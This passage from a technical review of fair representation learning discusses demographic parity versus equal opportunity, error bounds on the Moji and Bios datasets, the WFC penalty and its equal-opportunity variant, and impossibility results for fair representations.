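They tested the models on synthetic data and on ratings from about 6,000 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. In some experiments they varied how much the tastes of two groups overlapped, and in others they kept the data fixed and varied how much weight each model gave to fairness. Training for fair hidden vectors made the recommendations more alike across groups. But the amount of demographic information in the vectors poorly predicted which models gave fairer recommendations.

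These findings are compatible. Within one model, a stronger penalty can make both vectors and outputs depend less on group, while different models with the same leakage can differ in how much they use the remaining group information. Vassøy and colleagues also measured how similar recommendations were between groups, a form of parity that independence is meant to achieve, whereas the text experiments above measured something else.

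### A penalty for parity and a score for equal opportunity

WFC's penalty, like the parity version of the contrastive loss, is meant to produce demographic parity, but the fairness score measures equal opportunity. The two goals conflict when groups differ in how often they belong to a class.

In *Inherent Trade-offs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and Gordon showed how much error parity makes unavoidable. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another truly belong to the positive class. Under parity, the classifier labels the same percentage, q, of each group positive. At least |60 − q| percent of the labels in the first group are then wrong, and at least |20 − q| percent in the second. Whatever q is, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

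The same reasoning works for many classes if one replaces the difference in base rates with half the sum of the absolute differences in class shares. Shen and colleagues list the number of women and men in each occupation in the Bios training set. Nurses, for example, make up 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men. Half the sum of these differences over all 28 occupations is 22.7%. Under exact parity, the error rates for women and men would have to sum to at least 22.7%, or 11.4% on average. Current classifiers get about 18% of the biographies wrong, so the bound does not rule out parity at today's accuracy, but parity itself would require much of that error.

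The conflict is sharper on Moji because 80% of the training tweets in African American English are positive and 80% of those in Standard American English are negative. Under parity, the error rates for the two dialects must sum to at least 60%, so accuracy on the training set could not exceed 70%. In the test set, positive tweets are equally common in both dialects, so the lower bound on that sum is zero.

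A sentiment classifier that labels 75% of the tweets correctly in every combination of sentiment and dialect satisfies equal opportunity. On the training set, it labels 65% of the tweets in African American English positive (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%) and 35% of those in Standard American English. A penalty aimed at parity would push the classifier to shrink this 30-point gap, even though its fairness score is already perfect. Closing the gap while keeping the true positive rates equal across dialects requires labeling positive and negative tweets positive at the same rate, which makes the classifier useless.

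This may be why a large β lowers accuracy so much on Moji. A moderate penalty weakens the dialect shortcut, which helps on the balanced test set. A heavy penalty pushes predictions towards parity on the skewed training data, which also discourages the model from using genuine sentiment cues.

### The variant for equal opportunity

The equal-opportunity variant of WFC, which computes the penalty only on correctly labelled texts, did no better than WFC itself.

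| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moji | WFC | 75.2 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| Moji | Equal-opportunity variant | 75.1 | 91.0 | 85.9 |
| Bios | WFC | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |
| Bios | Equal-opportunity variant | 82.1 | 89.0 | 97.4 |

The variant's objective differs from equal opportunity because it pools the correctly labelled texts of all classes. The hidden vector can then be independent of the attribute only if class and attribute are unrelated among those texts. On Moji's training set, a classifier could achieve this by correctly labelling only 20% of the tweets in the two common combinations of sentiment and dialect, and 80% in the two rare ones. Each combination would then have 8,000 correctly labelled tweets, so sentiment would be unrelated to dialect among them, but the true positive rates for the two dialects would differ by 60 points in both classes.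 At β = 1, training evidently stays far from this outcome, but a better optimiser or a larger β would move the classifier towards it.

A penalty that matched the score would compare groups separately within each true class, as the second half of Lemma 1 does. Leteno and colleagues did not test such a penalty, and their batches of 128 biographies would be too small to estimate a separate distance for each of the 28 occupations. The equal-opportunity version of the contrastive loss makes comparisons within classes, but it scored four points lower than the parity version on Moji and only about one point higher on Bios. Matching the loss to the score is apparently not enough if the loss is hard to train.

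### Impossibility results

Some theoretical work goes further and questions the whole approach of removing group information. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when it could improve predictions for each group. They call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that an ordinary classifier would have used. They call it harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label. Their argument has three steps:

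1. An ordinary classifier uses group features only if they help predict the label in the training data, so effectiveness requires that they do.
2. Discarding group features costs nothing only if they do not help predict the label in the test data, so harmlessness requires that they don't.
3. If training and test data follow the same distribution, both conditions cannot hold.

They then compared adversarial training with ordinary training on five medical image datasets, in 660 runs. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial training never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and sometimes it did much worse. They also deliberately biased the training data and tested on unbiased data. Adversarial training then helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias came from corrupted images and the attribute was easy to recognise. It helped little when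 they dropped samples from one group or corrupted its labels.

The results for text only partly fit this. On Bios, where training and test data have the same mix, WFC did not significantly improve accuracy, as the theorem suggests. Moji resembles the case of dropped samples, since one sentiment is rare in each dialect, but most fairness methods improved accuracy there. The pattern in medical images may not carry over to text. The first step of the proof also assumes an ideal classifier that stores only the information needed for its predictions, and the barely trained Moji network, with 85.7% leakage, clearly did not meet that assumption.

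Jones and colleagues judge methods by predictive performance. Their theorem does not rule out reducing the gaps between groups by accepting some loss of accuracy. Their objection applies to claims that removing group information makes a classifier better for everyone.

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) ask whether one could clean a representation once and then let anyone build fair classifiers on it. They prove that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every mix of people, unless it allows only classifiers that give everyone the same label. Suppose a representation reduces each biography to "clinical" or "other", and half the women and half the men in the original data are clinical. A classifier that accepts only the clinical biographies satisfies parity on that data. If 70% of the women and 30% of the men who apply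 to another employer are clinical, the same classifier has a parity gap of 40 percentage points.

Knowing the mix in advance makes it possible to guarantee parity, but not fairness definitions that depend on the true label. Lechner and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no representation can both allow accurate classifiers for two different tasks and guarantee equal true and false positive rates across groups on both. A representation that allows accurate classifiers for both tasks has to keep the information each one needs, so a user could apply the classifier for one task to the other, where its errors might fall mostly on one group.

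### Fair labels from a leaky vector

The developer of a single classifier can argue that these results set too strict a standard. Lechner and colleagues want a representation to be safe even if its users ignore fairness or intend to discriminate. They accept that parity is possible when the designer knows the data on which the classifier will be judged. WFC trains the hidden layer and the output layer together for one set of labels, and nobody else needs to use the hidden vector. It is therefore enough that this output layer, rather than every output layer someone might attach, does not turn the remaining group information into unequal labels.

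The results for WFC support this reply. On Bios, WFC made the predicted labels fairer, although an attacker could still identify gender almost every time. Some of the remaining gender information may also be useful for the task, since accuracy declined as heavier penalties removed more of it.

But accepting this reply means losing the guarantee that made hidden layers attractive. If the vector is independent of gender, the predicted labels are too, whatever the output layer. When the vector still reveals gender almost perfectly, the fairness of the labels depends on the output layer's weights and the texts it receives. If the mix of texts changes, or if someone retrains the output layer on the same vectors without a penalty, the gap may return while leakage stays the same. The developer can detect this only by comparing the predicted labels across groups again.
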